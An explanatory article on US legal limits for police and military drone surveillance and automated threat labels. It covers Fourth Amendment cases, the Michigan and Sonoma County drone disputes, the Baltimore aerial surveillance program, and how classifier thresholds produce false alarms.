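# Legal limits on police and military drones over cities, and the rules for automated threat labels

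## Legal terms and who makes the rules

Police departments and armed forces fly drones over cities to watch people and, in a few places, to use force against them. No single American law covers the practice. The rules come from the Constitution, Congress, the federal aviation regulator, states and cities, and Defense Department policies, and each was written to deal with a different problem. Many of these rules predate software that labels people or objects in drone video as threats.

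In an invented example, a caller tells the police that two men are quarrelling outside a shop. The department runs a drone-as-first-responder program, which sends drones to emergency calls, often before officers arrive. Within two minutes a drone is over the street, recording the two men, some passers-by and the yards behind the shops. Software draws a box around something in one man's hand and labels it a handgun. A dispatcher tells the approaching officers that the man is armed, and they get out of their car with guns drawn.

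*Drones and Robots*, a guide from the digital rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), lists live high-definition video, thermal cameras and license plate readers among the equipment that police drones can carry. It also mentions experiments in using drones to tell whether people on the ground have guns.

The department in this example flew an aircraft, watched people with it, labelled one of them and sent officers who threatened force. Permission for one of these acts does not cover the next. For example, police can conduct an illegal search during a legal flight, and officers who respond to an accurate label can still shoot someone without justification.

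| Act | In the example | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| Flying | The drone crosses the city | Federal aviation statutes and regulations |
| Watching | The camera records the street and the yards | The Fourth Amendment to the Constitution; state and city surveillance laws |
| Labelling | Software marks a handgun | Few rules of its own; mostly the law on what police may do with the information |
| Using force | Officers point guns at the man | The Fourth Amendment for police; the law of armed conflict for soldiers at war |

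### Who makes the rules

Courts decide what the Constitution requires when somebody challenges police conduct, and their rulings set a minimum. Legislators can demand more of the police than the Fourth Amendment does, but a law that allowed force the Constitution forbids could be challenged in court, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Excessive Force and the Fourth Amendment* (2025). Congress writes federal statutes and can attach conditions to federal money, but it typically cannot order states and cities to adopt federal policing policies. State legislatures and city councils therefore write much of the law on how local police use drones.

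The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aviation safety and the efficient use of airspace, and no state or city may regulate either, at any altitude. Lawyers call this preemption, meaning that federal law displaces state law. The FAA's *State and Local Regulation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS)* (2023) says that a state may not even copy the FAA's safety rules and enforce them as its own. A city that banned drones from its whole sky to protect privacy would very likely lose in court, as Newton, Massachusetts, did in 2017 over restrictions that amounted to such a ban.

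According to the FAA, states and cities may still generally pass privacy laws, regulate police use of facial recognition, choose where drones take off and land, and require police to get a warrant before using a drone for surveillance. A narrow privacy rule for low flights over schools or parks would probably also be allowed. So a city council could restrict what the police in the example record and what software they run on the video, but it could not set safe altitudes or flight paths. The FAA document is the agency's reading of the law, and judges can disagree with it.

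The rules also differ in how hard they are to change. A statute binds everyone it covers, including government departments, until the legislature amends or repeals it. An agency issues a regulation using power that Congress gave it, normally after publishing a proposal and taking comments, which can be slow. *Beyond Line of Sight*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that the FAA's current rules, known as Part 107, keep most commercial drones within sight of a pilot or observer unless the agency grants a waiver. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*, reported that the proposed rules for routine longer flights, Part 108, were still under federal review on December 3, 2026.

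An internal directive is an order from the head of a department to the department's own staff. It is weaker than a law because the department can rewrite or waive it, and an outsider usually cannot enforce it in court. A police chief's written policy on drones works much the same way.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Because it is a directive and not a statute, the Trump administration could update it without a vote in Congress. It did so in 2026, and Senator Ruben Gallego responded with a letter to the defense secretary demanding clarification, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

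Some legislators want to write the human-judgment standard into law. A bill text from March, published by the Office of Senator Slotkin (2026), would do this and would tie other military uses of AI in autonomous weapons to the directive "dated January 25, 2023". Because the bill specifies that date, a later Pentagon rewrite of the directive would presumably not change the statutory standard. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, in Arms Control Today, reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put similar language into its draft of the annual defense bill. Price (2026) reported in *U.S. military forges ahead on autonomous weaponry* that Congress was still considering safeguards of this kind in late October.

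### When watching becomes a search

The Fourth Amendment protects people in their "persons, houses, papers, and effects" against unreasonable searches and seizures. A warrant must rest on probable cause and describe the place the police will search and what they will seize. A court first decides whether the police conducted a search and, if they did, whether it was reasonable. If they did not, the Amendment's limits on searches do not apply.

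Older cases looked for a physical trespass on private property. A drone need not touch anything, so most disputes about drones turn instead on a test that comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967). Federal agents suspected Charles Katz of passing gambling information by telephone. They fixed a listening device to the outside of a public phone booth and recorded his half of the calls. The Supreme Court held that this was a search, even though the device never penetrated the booth's wall. Justice John Marshall Harlan, in a separate opinion excerpted in the National Constitution Center's *Katz v. United States*, set out the two conditions that courts have used since:

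- The person actually expected privacy.
- The expectation is "one that society is prepared to recognize as 'reasonable.'"

Katz's phone booth was partly glass, and the government argued that anyone could see him in it. The Court answered that he had gone in to shut out "the uninvited ear", and that his words were still private even though he was visible. This reasoning is less help to a person being filmed, because the Fourth Amendment doesn't protect what people knowingly expose to the public. Two men quarrelling on a pavement are in plain view, so filming them for a few minutes is hard to call a search. Back yards are harder to decide because the Amendment protects a home's curtilage, the yard and other space immediately around it, as well as the home itself. A fence can block the view from the pavement but not from above, and courts have to decide how much that should count against the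 owner.

Judges have complained about the *Katz* test from the start, and the complaint is fair because the second condition depends heavily on what judges think society accepts. Justice Hugo Black dissented in 1967, arguing that the Amendment covers tangible things and that the Court should not rewrite it. Justice Neil Gorsuch said in 2026 that he would drop the test and instead ask whether the police had searched someone's papers or effects.

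The U.S. Supreme Court still uses the *Katz* test. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), five justices applied it to a bank robbery case in which police had made Google hand over location records for phones near the bank. Gorsuch agreed with the result for his own reasons. The government argued that two hours of records was too little to count as a search. The majority rejected any exception for short periods ("Where the Fourth Amendment applies, it applies") and pointed out that the recordings in *Katz* ran to only 18 minutes. It also held that whether something is a search cannot depend on what the police find.

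How far this ruling applies to a drone over a street is uncertain. The majority stressed that a phone follows its owner into homes and doctors' offices, and it distinguished the case from *United States v. Knotts* (1983), in which police used a radio beeper to follow a car on public roads. A camera that records only the street looks more like the beeper, at least when the recording is short.

The police can search legally, but they usually need a warrant, which is a judge's advance permission to search or arrest. The judge may issue one only on probable cause, which is a fair probability, based on facts, that the police will find a crime or evidence of one. An arrest also requires probable cause. A brief stop requires only reasonable suspicion, a lower standard that still requires specific facts and not just a hunch. In the example, the caller's report and the handgun label together might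 justify stopping the man for questions. The label alone would be weaker grounds because many states let adults carry a handgun in public, so even a correct label could describe something legal.

A defendant who wins an argument about a search may not benefit from it. Courts often exclude evidence from an unlawful search at a criminal trial, but they make an exception when officers relied in good faith on a warrant. The UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says Okello Chatrie will probably lose for that reason, although the Supreme Court's ruling will bind the police in later cases.

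### What the software does

The program that marked the handgun is a classifier. It takes sensor data, here a patch of video, and produces a label with a score, such as "handgun, 0.87". Developers usually train a classifier on many images that people have labelled. The score measures how strongly the image matches the pattern the classifier learned. It can be read as an 87% chance that the object is a gun only if someone has checked the scores against real outcomes in similar conditions.

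Somebody also has to choose a threshold, the score at which the system raises an alert. The man in the example triggers an alert at a threshold of 0.80 but not at 0.90. An engineer at the vendor, a police administrator or the operator on duty may make this choice.

Any threshold produces two kinds of error. A false positive is an alert about something harmless, such as a phone the software marks as a gun. A false negative is a real gun that the software misses. With the same classifier and images, raising the threshold can reduce false positives but risks more false negatives.

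When threats are rare, most alerts can be false even if the classifier seems accurate. Suppose a drone films 10,000 people, 10 of whom carry a visible gun. The classifier catches 9 of the 10 and wrongly marks 1% of the other 9,990, or about 100 people. Only 9 of the roughly 109 alerts, about 8%, are correct. If a higher threshold means that the classifier wrongly marks only 0.1% of unarmed people but catches only 6 of the 10 guns, it raises about 16 alerts, 6 of them correct, and misses 4 armed people.

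These invented figures matter to the legal standards above because an officer who hears "the man is armed" cannot know whether the alert came from a system that is right 8% of the time or 80%. Courts have declined to define probable cause as a percentage, so no fixed accuracy rate makes a label good enough. The label's weight depends on the other facts, such as what the caller said and whether a person looked at the video before passing the alert on.

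### Force by police and by soldiers

An officer who uses force to stop or arrest someone has seized that person, and the Fourth Amendment requires the seizure to be reasonable. Courts judge reasonableness from the viewpoint of a reasonable officer on the scene. They consider how serious the suspected crime was, whether the person posed an immediate threat, and whether the person was resisting or fleeing. Deadly force is lawful when the officer has probable cause to believe that the suspect threatens serious physical harm to the officer or others. The Congressional Research Service notes that merely having a weapon does not always meet that standard. A shooting can be lawful even if the suspect had no weapon, provided the officer reasonably believed that the suspect was reaching for one.

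A false positive could therefore lead an officer to kill an unarmed man without making the shooting unlawful. *Barnes v. Felix*, which the Supreme Court decided unanimously in May 2025, gives courts more room to examine how an officer's mistaken belief arose. A deputy near Houston had stopped Ashtian Barnes for what the Michigan State Police's *Legal Update No. 164* (2025) describes as suspected toll violations. The deputy stepped onto the sill of the car and shot Barnes as it began to move. The lower courts looked only at the moment of danger, but the Supreme Court told them to consider the relevant events leading up to it as well. The case did not involve software, but on the same reasoning a court could examine an automated alert that came before a shooting, including what the officers knew about its reliability.

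Soldiers in an armed conflict work under a different rule from police. The state must protect the people police deal with and bring those it suspects of a crime before a court, so police must justify killing a person by what that person is doing. An army at war is trying to defeat an opposing force. The law of armed conflict, the international rules on fighting a war, therefore generally lets soldiers attack enemy fighters because of their status, even when those fighters threaten nobody at that moment. Soldiers may not attack fighters who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, or civilians, unless they are taking a direct part in the fighting. A label therefore carries more legal weight in war. A police officer who sees the label "armed" still needs evidence of a serious threat, while the label "enemy fighter", if it is correct, may be the main legal ground for an attack.

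## A drone over one home: Long Lake Township v. Maxon

According to *Peeping Town* (Massa, 2025), no court had considered drone surveillance under the Fourth Amendment until a township in northern Michigan sent a drone to photograph Todd and Heather Maxon's land. The township was looking for junk cars, but the Amendment still applied because it restricts zoning officials and their contractors as well as the police.

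In 2007 Long Lake Township sued Todd Maxon for storing salvaged vehicles in breach of its zoning ordinance. It dropped the case in a settlement and promised not to sue again over the same facts, so Maxon could apparently keep what he already had. In 2016 neighbours complained about the amount of junk. Trees and buildings hid most of the land from the road, according to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Long Lake Township v. Todd Maxon* (2024), so the township hired a contractor with a drone. The contractor photographed and filmed the property three times between April 2017 and May 2018, without a warrant or the Maxons' permission. In 2018 the township sued again, arguing that the pictures showed far more salvage than before.

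The Maxons asked the trial judge to exclude the images. The judge refused, ruling that the flights were not a search. In 2021 the Michigan Court of Appeals disagreed, two to one. According to *Unmanned Aircraft Systems and the Constitution*, from the law firm Wiley, the majority held that a low, unmanned flight aimed at one person's property was different in kind from the piloted flights that the U.S. Supreme Court had allowed.

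The Michigan Supreme Court set that ruling aside in 2022. It told the appeals court to decide instead whether a judge could exclude evidence from a zoning case if the flights had been illegal. A slightly different panel ruled that a judge could not, again by two votes to one. On May 3, 2024, the state's Supreme Court unanimously agreed.

### Why the township could use its pictures

Courts exclude evidence from an unlawful search under the exclusionary rule, which the Constitution does not mention. The U.S. Supreme Court created the rule in *Weeks v. United States* (1914), after federal marshals had searched a man's home without a warrant, and extended it to state courts in *Mapp v. Ohio* (1961). Judges now justify it as a deterrent, because officers have less reason to search illegally if they cannot use what they find. Courts weigh that benefit against the loss of reliable evidence. On this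 basis the U.S. Supreme Court has refused to apply the rule in grand jury proceedings, parole hearings, civil tax cases and deportation hearings.

The Michigan Supreme Court thought excluding the pictures would have serious drawbacks. Without them, the township would have struggled to prove what lay behind the trees, and the alleged violation was still going on. The justices borrowed a comparison from the deportation case, reasoning that presumably nobody would stop an agency from cleaning up a leaking hazardous waste dump because it had obtained its evidence improperly. They also thought exclusion would deter very little, since the township wanted only an order to bring the property into compliance and had not asked for a fine.

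The court's reasoning about deterrence is weak. A police officer who searches illegally risks losing a criminal case, so excluding the same evidence from a later tax case may add little deterrence. A zoning official rarely has a criminal case to lose, so if the official can use the pictures in zoning cases, the exclusionary rule gives the official no reason to get a warrant.

The ruling is limited to civil cases that enforce local zoning and nuisance ordinances and seek only an order about future conduct. The justices noted that the analysis might differ if a township asked for fines for past violations.

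The justices declined to say whether the flights were a search because the township could use the images either way. The 2021 opinion that they were a search no longer has legal force. The Institute for Justice's *Michigan Supreme Court Creates Giant Loophole for Warrantless Surveillance* (2024) gives the view of the Maxons' lawyers, but "loophole" is a fair word for this kind of case, because a Michigan township can repeat the flights and use the images in court.

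### Five Supreme Court cases, none about drones

A court that did answer the question would start from five U.S. Supreme Court decisions, each decided by one vote. Governments rely on the three about aircraft, and residents usually reply with the other two.

| Case | What the government used | Vote | A search? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *California v. Ciraolo* (1986) | Plane at 1,000 feet over a back yard | 5–4 | No |
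| *Dow Chemical v. United States* (1986) | Plane with a mapping camera, 1,200 to 12,000 feet over a factory | 5–4 | No |
| *Florida v. Riley* (1989) | Helicopter at 400 feet over a greenhouse | 5–4, no majority opinion | No |
| *Kyllo v. United States* (2001) | Thermal imager aimed at a house from a car | 5–4 | Yes |
| *Florida v. Jardines* (2013) | Drug-sniffing dog on a porch | 5–4 | Yes |

In *Ciraolo*, police in Santa Clara, California, had an anonymous tip about marijuana in a yard. Two fences, six and ten feet high, blocked their view, so they hired a plane and recognised the plants from the air. The majority reasoned that anyone flying in public airspace could have glanced down and seen the same thing. Justice Lewis Powell argued in dissent that airline passengers get a fleeting, anonymous view of the ground and have no reason to study one particular yard.

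After Dow Chemical refused the Environmental Protection Agency a follow-up inspection of its 2,000-acre plant in Midland, Michigan, the agency hired an aerial photographer instead of seeking a warrant. The Court treated the factory grounds as more like an open field than the curtilage of a home, and the camera was a standard one for making maps. The majority warned that using highly sophisticated equipment not generally available to the public, such as satellite technology, might require a warrant.

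In *Riley*, a Florida deputy could not see into a greenhouse behind Riley's mobile home, so he circled over it twice in a helicopter and saw marijuana through a gap where roof panels were missing. Four justices stressed that the helicopter was flying legally, that the deputy had seen no intimate details, and that he had caused no undue noise, wind or dust. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor supplied the fifth vote against Riley, but she asked whether members of the public regularly fly that low, not whether aviation rules let them. She concluded that Riley had failed to show that they don't. The four dissenters also thought that a legal flight was not enough, so a majority of the Court agreed that following aviation rules did not by itself decide the case.

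Federal agents in *Kyllo* suspected a man in Oregon of growing marijuana under heat lamps. Their thermal imager showed that part of his roof and one wall were unusually warm. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote for the majority that officers conduct a search when they use technology to learn details about the inside of a home that they could otherwise learn only by entering, at least when the technology is "not in general public use". The dissenters thought the agents had only measured heat that had already left the house.

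In *Jardines*, Florida police brought a trained dog onto a porch to sniff for drugs. Visitors have implied permission to walk up to a front door, knock and wait briefly, but bringing the dog exceeded that permission. The majority therefore found a search based on the physical entry, without needing to decide what privacy the owner could reasonably expect.

### From a plane to a drone

The government's best argument, which comes from *Ciraolo*, is that if any member of the public may fly somewhere and look down, a police officer may too. This gives officers a clear rule, and cheap consumer drones strengthen the argument because far more people can now take aerial pictures. When a resident of Sonoma County, California, asked in 2024 about a drone over her farm, an inspector replied that it had stayed over the public right of way and that the law required no warrant. Her lawyers say the drone's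 data show that it did not stay over the right of way.

The argument has a problem with altitude because the FAA's Part 107 rules set no minimum for small drones. The rules generally keep them below 400 feet, roughly where the *Riley* helicopter flew. If a legal flight were enough, an official could fly a drone just above a fence. O'Connor's test would stop that in most places today, but it gives less protection as hobbyists and delivery companies fly more drones at low altitude. The "general public use" condition in *Kyllo* has the same weakness because anyone can buy a camera drone. Sonoma County paid about $5,000 each for five of its drones.

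The older cases also fit quiet drones badly. Under the *Riley* plurality's reasoning, a drone that raises no dust and makes little noise intrudes less than a helicopter, but a person who hears a helicopter can go indoors. Suzanne Brock, a Sonoma County horse trainer, neither saw nor heard the county drone that began filming from 625 yards away while she was working outside. Inspectors took at least 19 photographs, some of them zoomed in on the outdoor bathtub that she and her daughter used, according to the ACLU of Northern California's complaint for the residents in *Schmitz v. Permit Sonoma* (2025).

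The two cases that residents cite also have gaps. *Kyllo* protects the inside of a home, so it would cover a thermal camera aimed at a bedroom wall more easily than a zoom lens aimed at a patio. *Jardines* helps only if the drone physically enters the curtilage, and it is unclear how high the curtilage extends. In *United States v. Causby* (1946), the U.S. Supreme Court held that landowners control the low airspace they can use, but it did not set a height. The Michigan justices acknowledged that trespass law remains uncertain for low drone flights. With a good zoom lens, a pilot can also film the property without entering the curtilage.

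Kim argues in *Modern Drone Surveillance* that the aircraft rulings assumed short flights and observation with the naked eye. That overstates the case a little, since Dow Chemical lost even though the government used a precision camera, but the point about cost is sound. A plane needs a trained pilot, fuel and a runway, and few towns would pay for one to look at junk cars. Sonoma County's code inspectors made 700 drone flights in five years and took at least 5,600 pictures. In 1986 officials were unlikely to look at people in their yards from the air, and drones have made this much more likely.

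Federal precedents would still favor the government on a single daytime flight near 400 feet with an ordinary camera. Its case is much weaker if the drone hovers at 100 feet and zooms in on one family's yard. Repeated flights raise a further problem under *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a ruling on phone location records that matters more for the Baltimore surveillance plane.

### Alaska and California require a warrant

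State courts can interpret their own constitutions to protect more than the Fourth Amendment does, as Alaska's did in *State v. McKelvey*. State troopers flew past John William McKelvey's house at about 600 feet, between a quarter and half a mile away, and photographed his property with a zoom lens, Alaska Watchman (2024) reported. They used the pictures to get a search warrant. One officer testified that he could see buckets in the greenhouse only through the telephoto lens, according to the Alaska Court of Appeals' *John William McKelvey III v. State of Alaska*.

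Alaska's government made the lawful-airspace argument, saying that small planes are so common in the state that any passenger might look into a yard and take a picture. According to the EFF, the state also pointed out that the camera and lens were on sale to the public. The Alaska Supreme Court (2024) replied that a stranger's chance glimpse does not make it reasonable for police to fly out and point powerful optics at the space outside someone's home. The justices worried that people would stop using their yards freely. Their examples, quoted in the ABA Journal, included someone in a swimsuit and a parent doing "a silly dance" with children.

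This is a good answer to *Ciraolo*. A passenger forgets the yard within seconds, while police pick it out in advance, enlarge the pictures and keep them as evidence. The court's focus on zoom lenses is harder to defend, because a drone at 100 feet with an ordinary camera may show as much as a telephoto lens half a mile away. The Juneau Empire reported that two of the five justices wanted to require a warrant for any targeted aerial surveillance of a home, with or without a zoom lens. A spokesperson for the state's public safety department told the paper that the department's drone program had followed the same limits for nearly five years. If so, a warrant rule need not stop police from using drones.

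California's highest court had gone further in *People v. Cook* (1985), a year before *Ciraolo*. It held that officials need a warrant to watch a home and its curtilage from the air, whatever they use to do it. But Proposition 8, which voters passed in 1982, had already stopped California courts from excluding evidence in criminal cases unless the federal Constitution requires it. A defendant could therefore prove a violation of *Cook* and still face the photographs at trial. This limit does not affect a lawsuit that asks a judge to stop the flights.

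Three Sonoma County residents filed such a suit in June 2025, relying on *Cook*. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Northern California and the law firm O'Melveny & Myers represented them. The county had bought its drones in 2019 to find unlicensed cannabis, but by 2024 other matters, such as zoning and unpermitted building, accounted for 53 of 115 flights. In 2022 officials considered a rule against recording yards and homes without a warrant or an emergency. The supervisor who flew the most missions asked colleagues to "leave out language of warrants", according to the complaint, and the department's director approved a policy without the rule.

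The county settled on September 2, 2026. Its code inspectors must now get a warrant or a resident's consent before they use a drone to watch a home or its curtilage, except in emergencies. They may still film open fields freely. SecurityInfoWatch's *ACLU Settlement Curbs Code Enforcement Drone Surveillance in California* lists the other main terms:

- The county must tell residents when it has, or may have, watched their property with a drone.
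- Inspectors must generally delete images within 30 days unless an investigation is still open.
- The ACLU will receive flight logs every six months for two years.
- Each of the three residents receives $50,000.

The county denied the allegations and settled without admitting liability, so no judge decided whether its flights violated *Cook*. The settlement binds only the code enforcement division and sets no precedent for other counties. The warrant it requires can be an inspection warrant, which is easier to get than a criminal search warrant, but inspectors need probable cause if they expect to use the images in a criminal case.

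Humboldt County agreed in 2026 to stop using drones to search for illegal cannabis, according to *Landowners' lawsuit deal ends Humboldt County drone-and-fine marijuana code enforcement* (Bilyk, 2026).

### Keni Meyer's federal suit

Another Sonoma County resident, Keni Mae Meyer, had already sued in federal court and lost the initial ruling. The county cited Meyer, a dog trainer, for building code violations in 2019, and in March 2022 a state court ordered her to pay $377,660 in penalties. In December 2024 she sued the county and several of its employees, claiming they had flown drones over her land without a warrant.

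In *Meyer v. County of Sonoma* (2025), Judge Haywood Gilliam of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed all of Meyer's claims but gave her 21 days to try again. A federal complaint must contain enough facts to make its claims plausible, and the judge assumes those facts are true when deciding whether it does. Meyer's complaint had one sentence about the most recent flight, which gave its date as March 23, 2023, based on county records. Gilliam wanted to know what kind of surveillance it was, how close the drone came and who was involved in flying it. Her lawyers did not describe the drones as very low until a later brief.

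Kim objects that the county held most of this information. Plaintiffs normally get an opponent's flight logs and footage through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant records. Discovery usually starts only after the complaint has survived a motion to dismiss, so Meyer needed information from the county's records to reach the stage when the county would have to hand them over. Gilliam did not address this problem.

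Time limits further weakened Meyer's case. Kim reports that Meyer herself saw a drone over her property in the spring of 2020, but that flight was too old for most of her claims, which had a two-year limit. The 2023 flight was recent enough, but her complaint relied solely on the county's files to describe it.

The obstacle was serious but not absolute. Brock requested her photographs from the county under California's public records law and received them the next day. The complaint in the ACLU case gives dates, pilots' names and, for one flight, an altitude of 135 feet. A better-prepared complaint might have met Gilliam's standard on these points. But Brock knew to ask only because a county official had shown her some of the images, more than eight months after the flight. The settlement's notice requirement matters because people who never learn about a flight cannot request its records.

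More facts might not have been enough to win damages from the individual employees. Gilliam wrote that they would probably have qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless earlier cases had clearly established that their conduct was illegal. Meyer cited *Kyllo* and *Jardines*, but Gilliam answered that neither involved drones or any surveillance from the air. He knew of no case that had found such flights unconstitutional. Meyer's California claim rested on the state's general right to privacy, not on the search clause behind *Cook*.

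A judge can grant qualified immunity without deciding whether the conduct was legal, so the next plaintiff has no ruling to cite either. Kim argues that this cycle protects drone programs indefinitely. However, the county cannot claim qualified immunity, and the doctrine does not block an order to stop future flights. Meyer also asked for such an order, but she still had to plead facts about what the flights had done to her.

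Her lawyer told Courthouse News that she would add the missing facts (*California judge dismisses warrantless drone search suit*, 2025). By then, Meyer had lost her home. In September 2026 she said a court date on October 27 might return it to her (Reason, *California county used drones to spy on homes*, 2026).

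## Tracking a whole city: the Baltimore surveillance plane

The Maxons and Keni Meyer objected to flights over their own land, whereas in 2020 the Baltimore Police Department photographed most of the city at once from planes. It kept the pictures so that analysts could later trace the movements of people who had been outdoors. In 2021, a federal appeals court ruled that police conducted a search by using those pictures. The court's reasoning did not depend on the use of planes, so it would also cover drones that built up a similar record.

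### From a dot to a name

In August 2016, news reports revealed that Baltimore police had been flying camera planes for several months without telling the public. The department stopped the flights after an outcry. In December 2019, Commissioner Michael Harrison announced a second trial with the same contractor, an Ohio company called Persistent Surveillance Systems. The department named the six-month trial Aerial Investigation Research (AIR), and Arnold Ventures, a private philanthropy, paid for it.

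According to the Fourth Circuit's *Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle v. Baltimore Police Department* (2021), several planes flew separate orbits over the city for at least 40 hours a week. Their cameras took one picture a second, and each picture covered about 32 square miles. In good weather, the planes could cover about 90% of the city for an estimated twelve hours a day. The flights ended on October 31, 2020, after producing 6.7 million images.

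The equipment could have done more, but the contract limited flights to daylight and image resolution to one pixel per person or vehicle, so a person appeared as a blurred dot at full magnification.

A dot alone could not identify anyone, so the company employed 15 to 25 analysts, who worked in two shifts, seven days a week. Detectives could ask them for help with murders, attempted murders, shootings that caused injury, armed robberies and carjackings. An analyst found the crime scene in the images, picked out the dots near it and followed each one from image to image. The analyst could also run the images backwards to see where a dot had come from. This produced a track, a record of where a person or car had been and when.

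The contract also provided for linking AIR to the department's street cameras, license plate readers, gunshot detectors and dispatch system. If a track passed a street camera, the analyst could pull up its video from that moment and see the person. A plate reader could identify a car and help find it again after a track broke off. The company aimed to send detectives a first briefing within 18 hours and a fuller report within 72. A report could also cover the people a suspect had met and where those people went next. Live tracking required an emergency and a written request from the commissioner.

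The company was supposed to keep unused pictures for only 45 days. The Policing Project, a group at New York University's law school that audited the program, found that the company kept everything for the first three months. After that, one relevant police request was enough to preserve a whole day's pictures, so the company still kept pictures from most days. In early 2021 it deleted all but 14.2% of the images, which it kept for about 200 criminal cases.

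### Jones, Carpenter and the sum of many glimpses

Anyone may watch a car go by, and in *Knotts* the Supreme Court let police follow one with a radio beeper. Under the aggregation argument, a long series of lawful observations can still add up to a search, because it reveals things that no single observation does. A federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., accepted this argument in *United States v. Maynard* (2010). The judges wrote that an observer learns little about a woman from one trip to a gynecologist, but would interpret that trip differently if she visited a baby supply store a few weeks later.

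The same case reached the Supreme Court as *United States v. Jones* (2012). Police had used a GPS device to record a car's movements for 28 days. The Court ruled against the government because the officers had trespassed on the car, so it didn't have to decide whether the tracking alone was a search. But five justices, in two separate opinions, agreed that long-term GPS monitoring intrudes on privacy even on public roads. Justice Samuel Alito reasoned that police had rarely tailed a car for weeks because it was so expensive, and people therefore expected that they wouldn't.

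In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made that agreement a holding. Police investigating robberies of Radio Shack stores had obtained Timothy Carpenter's phone location records without a warrant. The records located his phone about 101 times a day, but only to within an area of one-eighth to four square miles. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. Because the phone companies logged everyone's location, police could choose a suspect and then look up his past movements. The Court did not decide whether obtaining records for a shorter period would be a search, and it said it was not questioning ordinary security cameras.

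I think a hundred observations can be a search even if one is not, because the combined record contains information that its parts do not, as in the gynecologist example. The more troublesome objection to aggregation is that police need to know in advance how many observations they may collect, and neither *Jones* nor *Carpenter* specifies a number.

### Eight votes to seven

Leaders of a Beautiful Struggle, a Baltimore activist group, sued with two residents in April 2020, before the flights began. One resident, Erricka Bridgeford, regularly went to the scenes of recent shootings, which made her more likely than most people to be photographed. The plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops disputed conduct while a case is pending. The trial judge refused, and a divided panel of the Fourth Circuit upheld the decision. By the time the full court heard the case in March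 2021, a new mayor had taken office and the city had ended the program. Eight of the fifteen judges held that the dispute was still live because the police had kept pictures and reports, and they ruled for the plaintiffs.

The trial judge had thought AIR could track people only briefly, since it showed them as anonymous dots and lost them every evening. The data in *Jones* and *Carpenter* also had gaps. Chief Judge Roger Gregory, writing for the majority, replied that because most people start and end the day at home, an analyst could follow a dot from a crime scene to a house, then track whoever left the house the next morning. He cited a study of phone records from about 1.5 million people, in which four randomly chosen points could single out 95% of them.

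The audit supports Gregory on this, though he wrote that he did not rely on it because it was not in the trial record. In one investigation, analysts watched the home of a suspect's mother for two days and tracked the people who came and went. In another, they listed eleven stops a vehicle made over three days. The city had told the courts that AIR could not track people over several days. Its lawyers later explained that they had meant a continuous track.

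The trial judge had also treated the planes as one more investigative tool alongside street cameras and plate readers. Gregory answered that the police in *Carpenter* had needed other information to make sense of the phone records. A court must ask what the data allow police to work out, and the search occurs when they access the data. The city's lawyers argued that *Carpenter* was different because investigators there had already identified their suspect and only asked a company for his records. Gregory thought this made Baltimore's position worse, since the city had recorded the whole population itself to find the few people it wanted.

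All seven dissenters thought the case was moot because the program had ended. Five of them, led by Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson, also argued that AIR was probably constitutional. Judge Albert Diaz called its constitutionality a close question.

Wilkinson stressed that the cameras lost anyone who entered a building, and that analysts could not tell whether the person who came out was the same one. Even the majority accepted that many tracks lasted only a few hours. He saw no reason to forbid pictures of dots on public streets if *Ciraolo* and *Riley* let officials look into a back yard from the air. He also argued that phone records were cheap and instant, while an AIR track took hours of an analyst's work. That difference is a weak basis for a constitutional rule, because software that followed the dots automatically would remove it. His objection to the procedure was stronger, because the trial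 judge had a record of fewer than 100 pages, put together in a few weeks, and there had been no trial on how AIR worked.

Wilkinson also emphasized public safety. Baltimore had 348 murders in 2019 and 335 in 2020, and in 2019 its police cleared only 32.1% of homicides. He compared AIR to the drunk-driving checkpoints that the Supreme Court allowed in *Michigan Department of State Police v. Sitz* (1990), where officers stopped drivers they had no particular reason to suspect. He warned that cities might turn to something more intrusive than planes. Chicago already had at least 35,000 cameras, and officers could watch the feeds live and zoom in.

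The checkpoint comparison does not hold up well. A driver knows about a checkpoint and passes through it in minutes, and the police do not get a record of the driver's movements over the past month. In 2000 the Supreme Court also rejected similar checkpoints in Indianapolis because their main purpose was ordinary crime control. The murder figures explain why Baltimore wanted AIR, but they do not show that it worked, and the majority described the trial's results as mixed.

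How much the ruling limits police depends on whether they need a warrant to take the pictures or only to access them, which Gregory left unclear. He called accessing the pictures the search, which suggests that police could take them without a warrant and get one before looking someone up. But he also wrote that the program's "warrantless operation" was unconstitutional. If taking the pictures requires a warrant too, a program like AIR is probably impossible, because no judge could find probable cause to photograph an entire city.

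### Chatrie v. United States

*Carpenter* left open whether police conduct a search when they obtain a few hours of phone location data. The Supreme Court decided that question on June 29, 2026, by six votes to three.

In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. Police had no suspect, so they got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to hand over data on phones that were inside a virtual boundary at a particular time. The U.S. Supreme Court set out how Google and the police carried it out:

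1. Google supplied anonymous data on 19 users who had been within 150 meters of the credit union during the hour around the robbery.
2. The police chose nine of them, and Google showed where those nine had gone over two hours, including outside the boundary.
3. The police chose three of the nine, and Google identified them. One was Okello Chatrie.

Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the Court that the police had conducted a search when they acquired this data. Google's Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within some 20 meters, and could show which floor of a building it was on. Kagan rejected the government's argument that two hours of data was too little to count as a search, writing that even one trip can be private, such as a visit to a psychiatrist or a criminal defense lawyer. The two-hour limit also gave little protection, because officers could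 pick any two hours from a complete record. If the law allowed, say, six hours of data without a warrant, she asked, what would stop an officer from making a second request half an hour later?

The government also argued that Chatrie had given up his privacy by sharing the data with Google. In the 1970s the Court had ruled that people have no Fourth Amendment claim to records of their bank transactions or the phone numbers they dial, because they hand that information to a company. The majority declined to apply those rulings, reasoning that people who use ordinary phone services are not really choosing to share a log of their movements.

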